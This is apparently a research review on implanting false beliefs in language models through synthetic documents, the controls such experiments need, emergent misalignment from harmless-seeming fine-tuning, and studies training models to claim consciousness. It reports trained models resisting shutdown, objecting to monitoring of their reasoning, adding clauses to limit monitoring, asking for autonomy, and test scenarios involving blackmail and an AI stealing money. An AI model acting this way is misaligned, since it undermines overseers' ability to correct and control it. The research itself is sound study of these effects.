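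Besides coming from the same model, both sets of documents need the same prompts, revisions and filters. Real news articles would be a poor control for synthetic ones, because human text can disrupt a model even when its content is harmless. Tone instructions should match too. If the free-will prompt includes an instruction to treat the claim as settled and never hedge, the river prompt should include the same instruction for its claim about rivers. Comparing these river documents with a set written without that instruction would show whether confident writing alone affects moral verdicts.

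The experimenter should also count the answers in each arm that are incoherent or give no usable verdict. If a model gives usable answers to only 50 of 100 punishment dilemmas and chooses the long sentence in 30 of those 50, its rate is 30% of all dilemmas but 60% of the usable ones. Only the first figure would suggest that the model had become lenient. The experimenter should report both figures and check whether the same dilemmas produced unusable answers in every arm.

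Even in a matching format, articles about rivers are less related to punishment than articles about brains and courts, so the experiment still needs the accurate articles on the target's own subject. A single unrelated subject also gives a weak estimate of generic drift, since its effect may happen to be unusually small or large. Training a separate copy of the model on each of several randomly chosen subjects would give a range of changes to compare with the change after the free-will implant.

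## False facts with no moral content

The false claim about cake works better as an irrelevant implant if the model firmly believes it and if that belief doesn't change the model's other answers.

### Which facts are free of morals

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time and usually in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the facts into four classes by how plausible a model would find them before training.

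| Class | Facts | What the class contains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Claims that conflict with basic science or history | Bakers preheat the oven to 450°F and use frozen butter |
| Subtle | 5 | Technical claims that sound right until someone examines them | Roman concrete absorbs methane and uses it to seal its own cracks |
| Before knowledge cutoff | 5 | False versions of events that the pretraining data covered | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
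| After knowledge cutoff | 5 | False versions of events too recent for the pretraining data | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The two most plausible classes consist almost entirely of news, which usually has moral content. The facts from after the cutoff include the detention of Istanbul's mayor, a failed uprising in Syria and attacks on state legislators in Minnesota. Only an announcement about quantum gravity seems to have no moral content. Even the golf story is a poor choice, because in the false version Johnson refuses 200 million dollars out of loyalty and respect for tradition, and questionnaires on moral foundations include questions about loyalty.

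Some of the scientific and historical claims have the same problem. One is that the Berlin Wall was a fabrication by Western intelligence agencies. Another is that the bedrock under Antarctica would rebound so fast after the ice melted that seas would rise by 38 metres instead of 58, which matters when judging climate policy. The claims about cake, supersonic bees, geometric lightning and children who dream in black and white are safer. The claim about Roman concrete is nearly as safe, but it involves methane, a greenhouse gas, so it might be relevant to a dilemma about pollution.

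Most of the candidates with no moral content are therefore among the least plausible facts. An experimenter who wants an irrelevant implant that the model will readily believe may have to write a new one, such as the claim that a small regional museum moved to a new building in 2019.

### How many documents a belief needs

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. At 10,000 documents, models gave answers in line with most of the subtle claims and pre-cutoff events, but belief in the egregious facts kept growing with more documents. An experiment that used 10,000 documents per arm might therefore compare a firm belief about free will with a weaker one about cake.

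Repeating a smaller set of documents only partly solves this. When the researchers held the number of training steps fixed, they could implant the more plausible facts just as well with far fewer documents. But for one egregious fact, about a supposedly common programming comment that makes reviewers skip code, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered belief from 80% to 50% on open-ended questions.

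Models trained on paraphrases of a single description of a claim answered direct questions about it as well as models trained on varied documents, but they used the claim much less in related reasoning. Two experimental arms can therefore have the same number of training tokens and answer direct questions equally well, yet differ in how much the models use the implanted belief elsewhere.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a study of methods for comparing models, reused the cake claim with the standard 40,000 documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents to present exploiting flaws in training tasks as compatible with good behaviour. Each of these was about seven times as long as a cake document, so the set came to about 200 million tokens, ten times as much text as the standard cake set. A model trained on the standard cake set would be a poor control for an implant this much larger.

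### Why researchers mix in web pages

Slocum and colleagues added one web page for each synthetic document because models trained on synthetic documents alone brought up the implanted subject where it was irrelevant. They tested for this with closely related questions, distantly related questions, and unrelated questions containing words likely to trigger a mention. In one example, a user asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson facing moral dilemmas, and the reply worked the ALS drug Relyvrio and its invented trial result into the story.

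The other precaution was a short tag at the start of every synthetic document. If g is the tag and x₁ … x_T the document, the loss becomes

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | g, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The tag appears only as a condition, so the model learns what kind of text follows it but never learns to produce it. This makes the model less likely to raise the subject unprompted. The tag and the web pages worked best together. Removing the web pages increased stray mentions of the subject, and training the model to predict the tag as well as the text weakened the belief.

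All arms need the same tag and the same proportion of web pages. The experimenter can also put the tag before some of the dilemmas to check whether moral verdicts change only when the tag is present.

Training on a single subject also changes a model's activations on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. The researchers averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens and used an interpretability method to translate it into words. Depending on the model and the type of training, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training subject. The researchers also added the difference back into a small model trained on the cake documents. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model produced a heading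 about a cake-baking method.

An AI agent that could see these traces and ask the models five questions identified the broad subject or purpose of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which contained implanted false facts. An agent that had 50 questions but no traces did so for 39%.

The researchers suspect overfitting. Every document in a cake set is about cake, so a model can predict the set better by representing cake all the time. When the researchers removed the trace, three small models got worse at predicting their training documents. Two of the three got better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the trace had been making those predictions worse.

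Mixing web pages into the training data weakens the trace. Adding 4,000 pages to 40,000 synthetic documents reduced it considerably, and with 40,000 pages the agent could on average identify only the broad subject. However, belief in the false facts also weakened in Llama 3.2 1B, and less so in the other two models. The same training recipe can therefore produce a weak belief in one model and a firm one in another, which is another reason to measure belief in each arm.

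The cake arm would carry a trace of its own, but of cake rather than of brains and courts.

### Matching plausibility and belief depth

Slocum and colleagues measured belief depth with several kinds of test. They tested how widely a model used the claim about cake by asking it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. They tested whether the belief survived challenge by telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, asking it to find the errors in a text based on the claim, or having a second model argue against the claim over four turns. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations, to distinguish true statements from false ones, and checked how the probes classified the implanted claim.

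Most implanted beliefs did well on these tests, but the egregiously false ones were fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a passage about it. Letting Qwen3 32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens barely reduced its belief in any class of fact, and it rarely switched between accepting and rejecting a fact partway through.

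If the model believes the target but only half believes the control, the control arm measures the effect of reading many documents that the model partly rejects, rather than the effect of acquiring a false belief. Suppose the free-will model gives long prison sentences in 45 of 100 cases, down from 60, while the cake model still gives them in 60. The belief about free will may have caused the difference, but any firmly held new belief, including one about cake, could have had the same effect.

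Some evidence also suggests that models represent fragile implants differently. The researchers put 20 true and 20 false facts into a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to tell the two groups apart. The probes identified most of the false facts but missed all of those from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. They relied partly on a feature that responds to hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon. A model might treat the cake claim a little like a supposition and a plausible claim about brain research as ordinary knowledge. However, Slocum and colleagues warn that probes can also pick up side effects of training, so telling a false claim apart from true ones does not prove that the model disbelieves it.

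An experimenter can estimate a false claim's plausibility before writing any documents. Slocum and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions with a true and a false option to models not yet trained on the implant, and recorded the probability of the false option. This probability predicted how well the implant later worked, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. Asking the model to rate the claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted this much less well. The multiple-choice method still leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained, so it is good enough for choosing candidate claims but can't replace depth tests after training.

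Very plausible false facts also have a drawback. The researchers had chosen real events that were surprising, so the untrained model already favoured many of the false post-cutoff claims, and training had little to change in those cases. If the model starts out inclined to say that people have free will, implanting the opposite belief would require more revision than a control that confirms what the model already expects.

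It is unclear which of the four classes the free-will claim would fall into. All 24 facts are about things such as temperatures, dates and events, and Slocum and colleagues say they did not test normative beliefs. A philosophical claim may be easy to implant because no single fact refutes it, or hard because the pretraining data contains so many arguments on both sides.

The control documents should also match the free-will documents in tone. Words expressing surprise were much more common in the synthetic documents than in web text, and asking a model whether it held any surprising beliefs often made it reveal the implant. If the free-will documents repeatedly claim that science has overturned common sense, the cake documents should claim the same about traditional baking. Otherwise only the free-will model learns to favour claims that contradict common opinion, which could affect its moral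 verdicts.

### False facts compared with neutral data

An informal experiment tested how implanting three false facts in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters affected the models' other beliefs. The false facts were the claim about cake, the 2024 discovery of a dwarf planet called MakeMake II, and the idea that the value of a mathematical expression depends on one's location. The experimenter also trained separate copies of the larger model on three control datasets meant to differ in truthfulness.

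A probe then estimated the probability that various statements were true. Some were plainly true or false, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China." Others were related claims that the implant should have made more likely. The table gives the results for the larger model. The last column is the average probability for plainly true statements minus the average for plainly false ones, so a lower figure means the probe separated them less well.

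| Training data | Examples | Implanted claim, before and after | Change in related claims | True–false gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.88 |
| Cake baking | 40,000 | 0.09 to 0.47 | −0.02 | 0.78 |
| New dwarf planet | 60,000 | 0.85 to 0.94 | −0.06 | 0.73 |
| Variable mathematics | 80,000 | 0.40 to 0.94 | +0.16 | 0.67 |
| Airline dialogues (neutral) | 80,000 | – | – | 0.88 |
| Assistant conversations (truthful) | 80,000 | – | – | 0.89 |
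| Mathematics problems | 80,000 | – | – | 0.75 |

The experimenter concluded that false facts in particular make truth harder to separate from falsehood. The two sets of conversations support this, since neither reduced the gap. But the mathematics problems reduced it by 0.13, more than the false claim about cake did. The experimenter attributed this to the change of domain, which could also explain the effect of documents about baking or planets.

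The amount of training text is another possible explanation. The gap narrowed as the number of documents rose from 40,000 to 80,000, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the mathematical claim's outlandishness from the effect of training on twice as many documents. The controls always had 80,000 examples, which matched the document count for only one of the three facts, and their token counts were only roughly comparable. None of the controls consisted of synthetic documents. A better control would be a true fact implanted through the same procedure. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 such facts for their probe experiment but did not use them to look for side effects.

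The cake results also show why researchers need to check whether a model believes an implanted claim, because the same implant affected two models from the same family differently. After the standard 40,000 documents, the claim scored 0.47 on the probe in the larger model, and scores for related claims hardly changed. In the smaller model, the claim rose from 0.27 to 0.80, and related claims rose by 0.27 on average.

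The experiment included unrelated claims, such as that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. These stayed mostly stable in the larger model but shifted in the smaller one. The results are preliminary because the models were small and each group had only 20 statements. Still, they give reason to doubt that a false fact about cake has no wider effect in a model with 3 billion parameters. They don't show whether moral verdicts would shift too, because the probe measures only factual truth.

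### Documents labelled as false

Labelling the target documents as false keeps nearly all the words but does not reliably remove the belief. When Slocum and colleagues tested such labels, models still believed most of the facts.

Researchers placed a warning at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. In another version, they added a summary of exactly which parts were untrue. Both warnings weakened belief in egregious false facts but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. A label describing each document as a fake from "Makebelievistan" worked no better. When asked directly, models easily recognised from the warnings that the documents were untrustworthy, but they still absorbed the claims during training.

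In the free-will experiment, the model in a labelled arm could therefore acquire the target belief despite the label. If its verdicts on punishment also became more lenient, the experimenter might wrongly conclude that exposure to words about brains and courts was enough to cause the change. The same label would remove more of the belief when the claim is egregious, like the one about cake, so two labelled arms could differ in how deeply the beliefs were held even if the unlabelled pair matched.

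A different instruction did prevent the belief when the researchers turned the material into conversations between a user and an assistant. They used a system prompt to tell the model that the facts were false and that it should pretend they were true. Once they removed that prompt, the trained model no longer asserted the claims. They suggest that the model had learned to play a part, leaving its ordinary answers unaffected. In documents, the instruction to pretend reduced belief but did not reliably prevent it.

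Training a model to pretend might therefore provide an arm with the same subject and claims but without the belief. The experimenter would need to compare it with an arm trained on conversations without the instruction to pretend, because a comparison with ordinary documents would mix the effect of pretending with the effect of the chat format. They would also need to use depth tests to confirm that the model doesn't hold the belief, because the instruction worked in one format but only partly in the other.

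### Harmless content that still has side effects

Training a model on facts that have nothing to do with morality can still have harmful effects. The clearest example is that training on unpopular aesthetic preferences can cause misalignment, which Tan and colleagues also found. Models that had become misaligned through other training tended to express such preferences, so Woodruff, in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether training on the preferences would cause misalignment. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote training examples in which a user asks an open question about taste and the assistant names something most people dislike. The instructions for writing them did not mention harm or misalignment.

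After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the tests from the original insecure-code study. Woodruff reports "notably lower" misalignment from a control dataset in which the assistant expressed popular preferences in the same contexts and with the same force. Other versions varied the strength of the preference and let the assistant explain it. Unpopular preferences led to misalignment even when the assistant stated them mildly and at length. The results also held in Qwen2.5 32B.

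This comparison is well built because the popular preferences hold the subject, task and manner constant, but it is less clear what it shows about the cause. One reader pointed out that the model may have learned to say unpopular things, which would include advising someone to make money from fake designer handbags. To test this, the reader proposed looking at answers that are unpopular but ethical. The same concern applies to false facts, since a model that learns to contradict what most people believe about ovens might also do so about punishment.

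A cruder experiment raises the question of how to match the amount of change. In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 200 questions with correct but scatological answers. In one example, the user asks what one might find on a pavement and the assistant replies "Dog poo." The fine-tuned model then answered each of the eight standard questions 200 times. Most replies were fine, but a few were harmful, including a request for instructions on hacking a government database and a suggestion to mix household cleaning products. A control model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions gave fewer harmful replies.

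In the discussion that followed, Owain Evans, a co-author of the insecure-code study, noted that fine-tuning on benign data can cause misalignment rates of 1–2% on these questions, so an effect seen in only a few answers has to exceed that rate. Bostock also found that the model trained on scatological answers had to change more than the one trained on ordinary answers, although the questions and settings were the same. Loss started at about 6 nats on the scatological answers and about 3 on the ordinary ones, and both finished near 1.

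A control matched to the target belief in volume of documents can still be too weak if those documents surprise the model less. An experimenter can record the starting and final loss in every arm, which takes no extra work, and choose an irrelevant fact whose documents surprise the model about as much as the target documents do. But average loss may not show where the surprise falls, because most tokens in any article are ordinary prose and the few that contradict what the model has learned hardly affect the mean. Measuring loss separately on sentences that express the implanted claim would be more informative.

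Surprise does not fully explain the harmful answers. *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* kept the scatological theme but rewrote the answers in the language of mystical traditions that deny any division between self and world. The starting loss was higher, at about 7 nats, yet the model gave fewer harmful answers than Bostock's. A reader objected that the model had probably learned to talk like a mystic and little else. If so, the style gave the model a different persona, and matching the loss would not have controlled for that difference. Judging by its title, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* found another case in which rude but otherwise harmless language had wider effects.

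All of these experiments trained the assistant's own replies. The usual cake implant is less likely to affect the assistant's character, because its documents attribute the advice to bakers and textbooks. The risk is greater when researchers have to use chat format, as Slocum and colleagues did for the GPT-4.1 family. In their sample conversation for the cake claim, the assistant itself tells someone planning a course for apprentice chefs that professionals all bake at 450°F. This resembles the wrong trivia answers that made GPT-4.1 models harmful in Vaugrante and colleagues' experiments. An irrelevant implant delivered this way may cause a large shift of its own. Subtracting that shift would understate the target belief's effect, unless the target arm has the same side effect.

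### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have implanted a morally irrelevant false fact with synthetic documents and then measured the model's moral judgements. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) examined "moral alignment" after fine-tuning on different proportions of correct and incorrect data in areas such as code, finance and health. But it measured this with tests for emergent misalignment, and the incorrect data did not implant one particular belief.

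The size of the generic shift in moral verdicts after an irrelevant implant is therefore unknown, so experimenters cannot subtract it from the change after a free-will implant. In the available results, cake documents changed unrelated beliefs in a 3-billion-parameter model but mostly did not in an 8-billion-parameter model, and harmless assistant replies changed behaviour in some cases but not others.

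Several research groups have already trained models on the cake claim, so a first estimate should take little work. Researchers could give those models and the original models the same dilemmas, with enough repeated samples to distinguish a shift of a few points from noise. A result for the cake claim alone would not be enough, because the claim is egregiously false and the implanted belief is sometimes shallow. The estimate would also need to cover a subtle fact, such as the one about Roman concrete, and at least one plausible invented event with no moral content.

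## Training a model to say it is conscious, not conscious or a toaster

The closest published experiment to the missing one is *Consciousness Cluster* (2026), in which Chua, Betley and colleagues trained models on claims about themselves instead of cake. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to say it is conscious, and trained other copies to say they are not conscious, are running on a toaster, or are conscious humans. They then compared the models' preferences on subjects absent from the training data, such as being shut down. The researchers take no position on whether language models are conscious.

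### The training data and the tests

Before training, GPT-4.1 denies being conscious or having feelings. The training set consists of 600 short questions and answers in which the assistant says it is conscious and has feelings, but still identifies as an AI. The answers must not reveal the preferences under test. Chua, the lead author, says it would defeat the purpose if, for example, the model said that it has feelings and gets angry when it is shut down.

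The tests cover 20 preferences. In the single-turn tests, the model answers one question about a topic such as shutdown, moral status or the monitoring of its reasoning. In the multi-turn tests, an automated auditor plays a user who works with the model on a task, such as drafting a proposal to analyse models' reasoning for safety purposes.

The largest shifts concerned self-preservation, autonomy and the privacy of the model's reasoning. After training, GPT-4.1 sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, objected to having its reasoning monitored, and said that language models should be treated as moral patients (beings whose interests count morally) rather than mere tools. When the simulated user invited it to contribute to the monitoring proposal, it sometimes added clauses limiting the monitoring. Its views on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and on having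 a physical body did not clearly change.

The model remained largely cooperative. It carried out tasks that conflicted with its stated preferences, and it expressed more empathy towards people. In one of the ten prompt settings of an emergent misalignment test, it sometimes asked for unlimited autonomy, though its stated reason was to keep helping users.

### What each comparison arm adds

The original GPT-4.1 did not express sadness about shutdown, so the training evidently changed something. But this comparison does not rule out any rival explanation, and the original model is not a neutral starting point. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes a survey of how 115 models deny or hedge about their own experience, and argues that denial is a learned response to a certain class of questions. If that is right, training GPT-4.1 to claim consciousness may partly undo its earlier training, and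 some of the "new" preferences may be ones the earlier training suppressed.

The model trained to deny consciousness learned short answers in the same format as the model trained to claim it, so it controls for fine-tuning on questions about the model's own nature and for repeated mention of consciousness and feelings. Chua and colleagues report a broad shift in the conscious-claiming model compared with their baselines, which include the consciousness-denying model, so the topic alone is unlikely to explain the objections to shutdown and monitoring. But GPT-4.1 already denied being conscious. Before fine-tuning, it was probably much more likely to produce the denials than the claims, so training on the denials would have changed it less. Bostock's control for the scatological answers had the same weakness.

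The toaster arm is a useful control because GPT-4.1 does not normally say that it is running on a toaster. The claim is false and surprising, and it has no obvious moral bearing, so it is much like an irrelevant implant. Chua reports no significant difference in behaviour between the toaster model and the untouched one. This is evidence against generic drift and against the idea that any strange self-description makes a model ask for moral status or resist shutdown. It is weak evidence about the effect of emotional language, because an answer about a toaster does not need any.

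Neither control has the model make a surprising claim about minds. Its denial of consciousness is unsurprising, and its claim to be a toaster, though surprising, is not about minds. A copy trained to say that thermostats are conscious but that it is not would make such a claim, and would remove only the claim that the model itself is conscious.

The conscious-human arm tests whether the model has started to answer as a person would. People are conscious and also value survival and privacy, so a model that had adopted a human persona might express those preferences without drawing on any belief about AI consciousness. The GPT-4.1 trained to claim consciousness always described itself as an AI when asked, and the model trained to call itself a conscious human behaved "somewhat differently". These results weaken the human-persona explanation but don't rule it out. Part of the difference could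 come from the questions, since deleting weights or monitoring a reasoning trace means little to someone who claims to be human.

In the last arm, the researchers did no training and used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious. Its preferences generally shifted in the same directions as after fine-tuning, but by much more. Generic drift cannot explain this shift, because the model's weights did not change, so GPT-4.1 must already have been able to produce the pattern. The result does not rule out role-play, and if anything makes it more plausible, because telling the model to play the part produced a stronger version of the same pattern.

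All these comparisons have two weaknesses. The training data combined a claim to be conscious with a claim to have feelings, so none of the arms can separate the effects of the two. One reader also questioned the error bars in the multi-turn tests, which were based on six observations and ignored the auditor's randomness, and recommended about 30 audits per model and category. With so few observations, the tests could miss a modest shift in the toaster model.

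### Answers that GPT-4.1 would not have written

The same reader objected that the training answers did not sound like anything an AI would say, and suggested that the preferences might have spread so widely because the data was so far from the model's own style. To test this, the reader proposed keeping the questions but replacing the answers with ones the model writes when told to role-play a conscious AI.

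Chua first noted that training GPT-4.1 to say it was a toaster had no comparable effect, although those answers were also foreign to the model. Chua then trained a model on answers in its own style, with the same number of examples and the same settings, and the preference shifts became stronger. Under the surprise explanation from the insecure-code experiments, they should have become weaker, because text to which a model already assigns high probability should change it less.

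After seeing the result, Chua attributed it to the model's own answers being longer and saying more about consciousness and emotion. The two datasets had the same number of examples but different numbers of tokens. The comparison therefore can't isolate what style contributes, though it does show that the effect doesn't require an unfamiliar style. Longer answers also give a model more room to mention what a conscious AI would want. A repeat of the experiment should cut both datasets to the same length and have a judge remove answers that hint at the tested preferences.

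### Whether the preferences follow from being conscious

Other readers found the results unsurprising. Many people think that conscious beings deserve moral consideration. A model that has absorbed this view and then learns to call itself conscious could infer most of the other positions, including objections to being deleted, being used as a tool and having its thoughts monitored.

One reader tested the idea on the original GPT-4.1. The prompt described a future AI that is certainly conscious and asked the model to rate 20 ways of treating it, from −5 (bad) to +5 (good). The ratings, listed in the discussion of *Consciousness Cluster*, included +5 for granting the AI moral consideration, −4 for deleting its weights, −4 for shutting it down to free up computing power, −2 for monitoring its reasoning and 0 for red-teaming it. They correlated at 0.77 with the preference shifts in the study.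 The reader acknowledged that this was a single answer to a single prompt. The fit is also imperfect. For example, GPT-4.1 rated giving the AI a physical body at +2, but the trained model showed no clear preference for having one.

Unlike generic drift, this explanation leaves the belief as the cause. The model may hold a general view about how conscious AIs should be treated, learn that it is one, and draw the conclusion. On that account the training changed a premise about the model and left its moral principles alone. (A model playing a conscious AI would draw on the same knowledge, so the correlation can't separate belief from role-play.)

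In the free-will experiment, a model that stops believing in free will and then gives shorter prison sentences may have held all along that blame requires free will. Experimenters could check by asking the original model how courts should sentence offenders in a world where nobody has free will. If its answers match those of the model with the implanted belief, the change in belief would explain the shorter sentences. If they differ, either the training changed something else or the model doesn't apply its own principle consistently.

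Chua accepts that the preferences may come from pretraining and calls them new only because the original GPT-4.1 did not express them. But he thinks the objection doesn't explain differences between models, such as why Claude Opus 4.0 talks less about wanting autonomy than the trained GPT-4.1 does. Pretraining data also contains many depictions of hostile conscious machines, yet the trained model was friendly to people. The reader who ran the test replied that Claude also gave somewhat different ratings to the hypothetical questions, which suggests that models differ in their views on conscious AI before anyone trains them to claim consciousness.

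### Results on other base models

The same 600 examples had weaker effects in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, though in the same directions. According to the reader who questioned the error bars, DeepSeek showed almost no effect on most of the safety research questions in the multi-turn tests. Without any fine-tuning, Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1 had preferences similar to those of the trained GPT-4.1, although they express uncertainty about being conscious instead of claiming it. Anthropic and OpenAI trained their models differently in many other ways, so the Claude models can't serve as a control.

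Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, instead trained five small models with reinforcement learning. They wrote 100 questions about topics such as identity, fear of death and independence, and used 90 of them for training. Each model answered the questions, an untrained copy of it scored how human-like the answers were, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely. For the control, they reversed the sign of the reward, which produced a colder, more machine-like twin. They trained five pairs of twins for each model, and both twins in a pair started from the same random values.

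The table gives the score of the human-like models minus that of their twins, in percentage points. The bias test consists of questions about people from different social groups, and the context either gives enough information to answer or does not.

| Test | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −1.89 | −0.54 | −0.56 | −1.40 | −0.87 |
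| Bias test, answer left open | −1.62 | −0.82 | −0.38 | −3.58 | −0.87 |
| Bias test, answer settled | +1.52 | +0.02 | +0.16 | +0.44 | +0.48 |
| Changed an answer when the user doubted it | −0.38 | −0.29 | +0.25 | +1.58 | +2.92 |

TruthfulQA scores fell in every model, but the size of the fall varied more than threefold. The effect of a user's doubt depended on the model family. Llama clearly changed its answers more often and Gemma probably did, while the differences for Qwen were no larger than the variation between runs.

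As with good and bad advice, each difference combines the effects of both kinds of training. For four of the five models, Ishikawa and colleagues also deliberately compared human-like versions with twins that had moved less far from the original model, so part of the fall on TruthfulQA could be ordinary damage from further training. The exception was Qwen3 0.6B, whose human-like version had moved less than its twin but still showed the largest fall, which would not be expected from ordinary damage.

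These results show how much the side effects of one kind of self-description can differ between base models, even when the method and the questions stay the same. They are not evidence on whether a model can develop a wish to survive without being taught one, because the training included direct questions about whether the models want to continue existing.

### Self-descriptions that leave out consciousness

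Training data can change a model's attitude to being shut down without making any claim about consciousness. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open models on five accounts of what the word "I" refers to: the model's weights, its running process, its family of related models, its goal or its preferences. Each account had 1,200 questions and answers and the same training settings, so each trained variant is a mismatched control for the other four. A second model checked that no answer expressed a preference, a value judgement or a claim to have experiences.

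Hao and Ho then asked the models to approve or decline a change that would end one of these five things. The table shows how often the models declined, as an average of the rates listed for each of the five base models.

| What the change would end | Untouched models | Variant that identifies with it | Average of the other four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Running process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
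| Model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

Hao and Ho state that every variant became more protective of its own "self" than the untouched models were, by 8 to 52 points. Their model-by-model rates support this for weights, processes and families, but not for goals or preferences. The increases they state are close to the gap between each variant and the other four, which is positive in every row. (The figure for goals is shaky in any case. The untouched version of gpt-oss, one of the five models, reached a decision on only 9 of 64 prompts, and without it the rate rises by nearly 16 points.)

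The choice of comparison matters so much because the other variants are not neutral. A model that learns it is its goal also learns, by implication, that it is not its weights. Of the 47-point gap for weights, 18 points come from the variant that identifies with its weights and 29 from the reduced resistance of the others. The same thing can happen in any experiment that uses an opposite belief as the comparison. If one model is trained to affirm free will and another to deny it, a large gap in their verdicts on punishment could come mostly from the model that affirms it, and only a comparison with the untouched model would show this.

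Telling a model that it is its current process made it much more likely to refuse a restart, so claiming to be conscious is not the only self-description that can make a model resist shutdown. This evidence comes only from choices between stated options, with one training run per variant.

### From preferences to moral judgements

Most of these tests are about what a model wants for itself. The claim that language models deserve moral status is a moral judgement, but it concerns the model's own case, and a model could adopt it without judging a burglar or a liar any differently.

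*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* comes closer to moral judgement and reuses data from Chua and colleagues. The researchers took 3,096 answers that affirm or deny consciousness and subtracted the average activation for the denials from the average for the affirmations. They added the resulting vector to three small models while the models rated, from 0 to 10, how far various things have minds, feelings or intentions.

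| Rated by the model | Untouched | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 2.17 | 7.04 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 |
| Technology, such as cars and televisions | 1.88 | 6.82 |
| Mountains, trees, the wind and the ocean | 2.26 | 6.99 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.11 |

The steered models rated everything at about 7, including televisions. Humans were already rated at about 7 before steering, so their stable rating does not rule out that the vector simply pushed numbers up. A tendency to answer "7" would produce nearly the same table. The models' scores on reasoning tests did not fall, which makes a general breakdown unlikely, but those tests do not use a rating scale.

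The finding that steering makes survey answers on moral values more human-like rests on only five questions. Four are about sacrificing one's own interests for a loved one, and the fifth is about a relative marrying someone of another religion. None asks for a verdict on a case. The researchers mention a dilemma that would, in which only a sick human or a sick chimpanzee can receive medicine. Steering might make a model more willing to save the chimpanzee, since it led the model to attribute more mind to animals but barely changed how much it attributed to humans. The researchers also say that nobody has yet tested whether the model's view of its own consciousness causes the other shifts.

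All the fine-tuning described here trained the assistant's statements about itself, whereas documents about free will, or even about the moral status of AI systems, need not be written in the first person. Chua tried synthetic documents about consciousness early on and found that the method needs many more examples. The documents must also not describe what a conscious AI would want, which is harder to avoid in a long article than in a one-line answer.

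## Implanting the belief that AI systems are moral persons

An informal experiment posted online in 2026 used documents to implant a claim about the moral status of AI. The documents describe a 2027 report by a fictional research group, the Machine Cognition Consortium, on 14 "long-horizon" AI agents, which keep memories and pursue goals over long periods. The report finds that 11 of them meet all the core requirements for moral personhood. The summary on which the documents are based gives invented measurements, such as a self-continuity score within the normal human range, and concludes that the agents' interests create genuine claims on whoever deploys them. The implant therefore includes a moral premise, and the experiment tests whether the model applies it to particular cases.

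The experimenter generated 6,903 documents of about 1,000 tokens each and trained Qwen3-32B on them for three epochs, about 23 million tokens in total. This is close to the 20 million synthetic tokens in a typical run by Slocum and colleagues, but the experimenter used about a sixth as many distinct documents and no web pages.

The trained model scored highly on Slocum's tests of belief depth. The untrained model also tended to score highly when its prompt contained the summary. To score the tests, the experimenter wrote a second summary in which the Consortium reaches the opposite conclusion, and a judge model counted how often clear answers favoured the implanted finding over the opposite one. The experimenter never trained a model on the opposite finding. Many test questions contained the term "long-horizon", which may have cued the trained model to draw on its training documents.

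### A theft, an interview and several workplaces

The first moral test was a story set in 2028. An AI has taken money from its user's bitcoin wallet, and says it deserves the money because it had to write degrading clickbait without pay. The experimenter asked ten questions about the case, each in five versions, for 50 in total. The share of answers that sympathised with the AI rose from almost zero in the original model to 38% in the trained one. It was much higher still when the original model had the summary in its prompt.

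The 38% figure doesn't show whether the trained model became less sympathetic to the user, because the measure groups answers that favour the user with answers that favour neither side. The experimenter also warns against reading much into one scenario in which the AI is always the thief. A version about an underpaid human employee would show whether the model had simply become more lenient towards thieves.

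The experimenter then used Petri, a tool in which an auditor model holds a long conversation with the model under test and a judge model scores the transcript. The experimenter ran seven scenarios five times each. Some runs of the original model failed, so the comparison was often between five runs of the model with the implanted belief and four of the original.

| Scenario | What the model faces | Change after training |
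|---|---|---|
| AI welfare interview | Questions about its views on AI welfare | Much worse scores on many measures |
| Evidence of mistreatment | Confidential files suggesting that other models may be suffering | Worse scores, largely because it invented tool calls |
| Shutdown during a task | Notice of its replacement, and access to the shutdown script | Little |
| Chance to blackmail | Emails showing that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair | Little |
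| Deletion of another AI | An order to erase a long-running AI service that has said it wants to continue | Little |
| Unauthorised payment | An AI asking for compensation for degrading work | Little |
| Scarce resource | A choice between a human and an AI with equivalent needs | Little |

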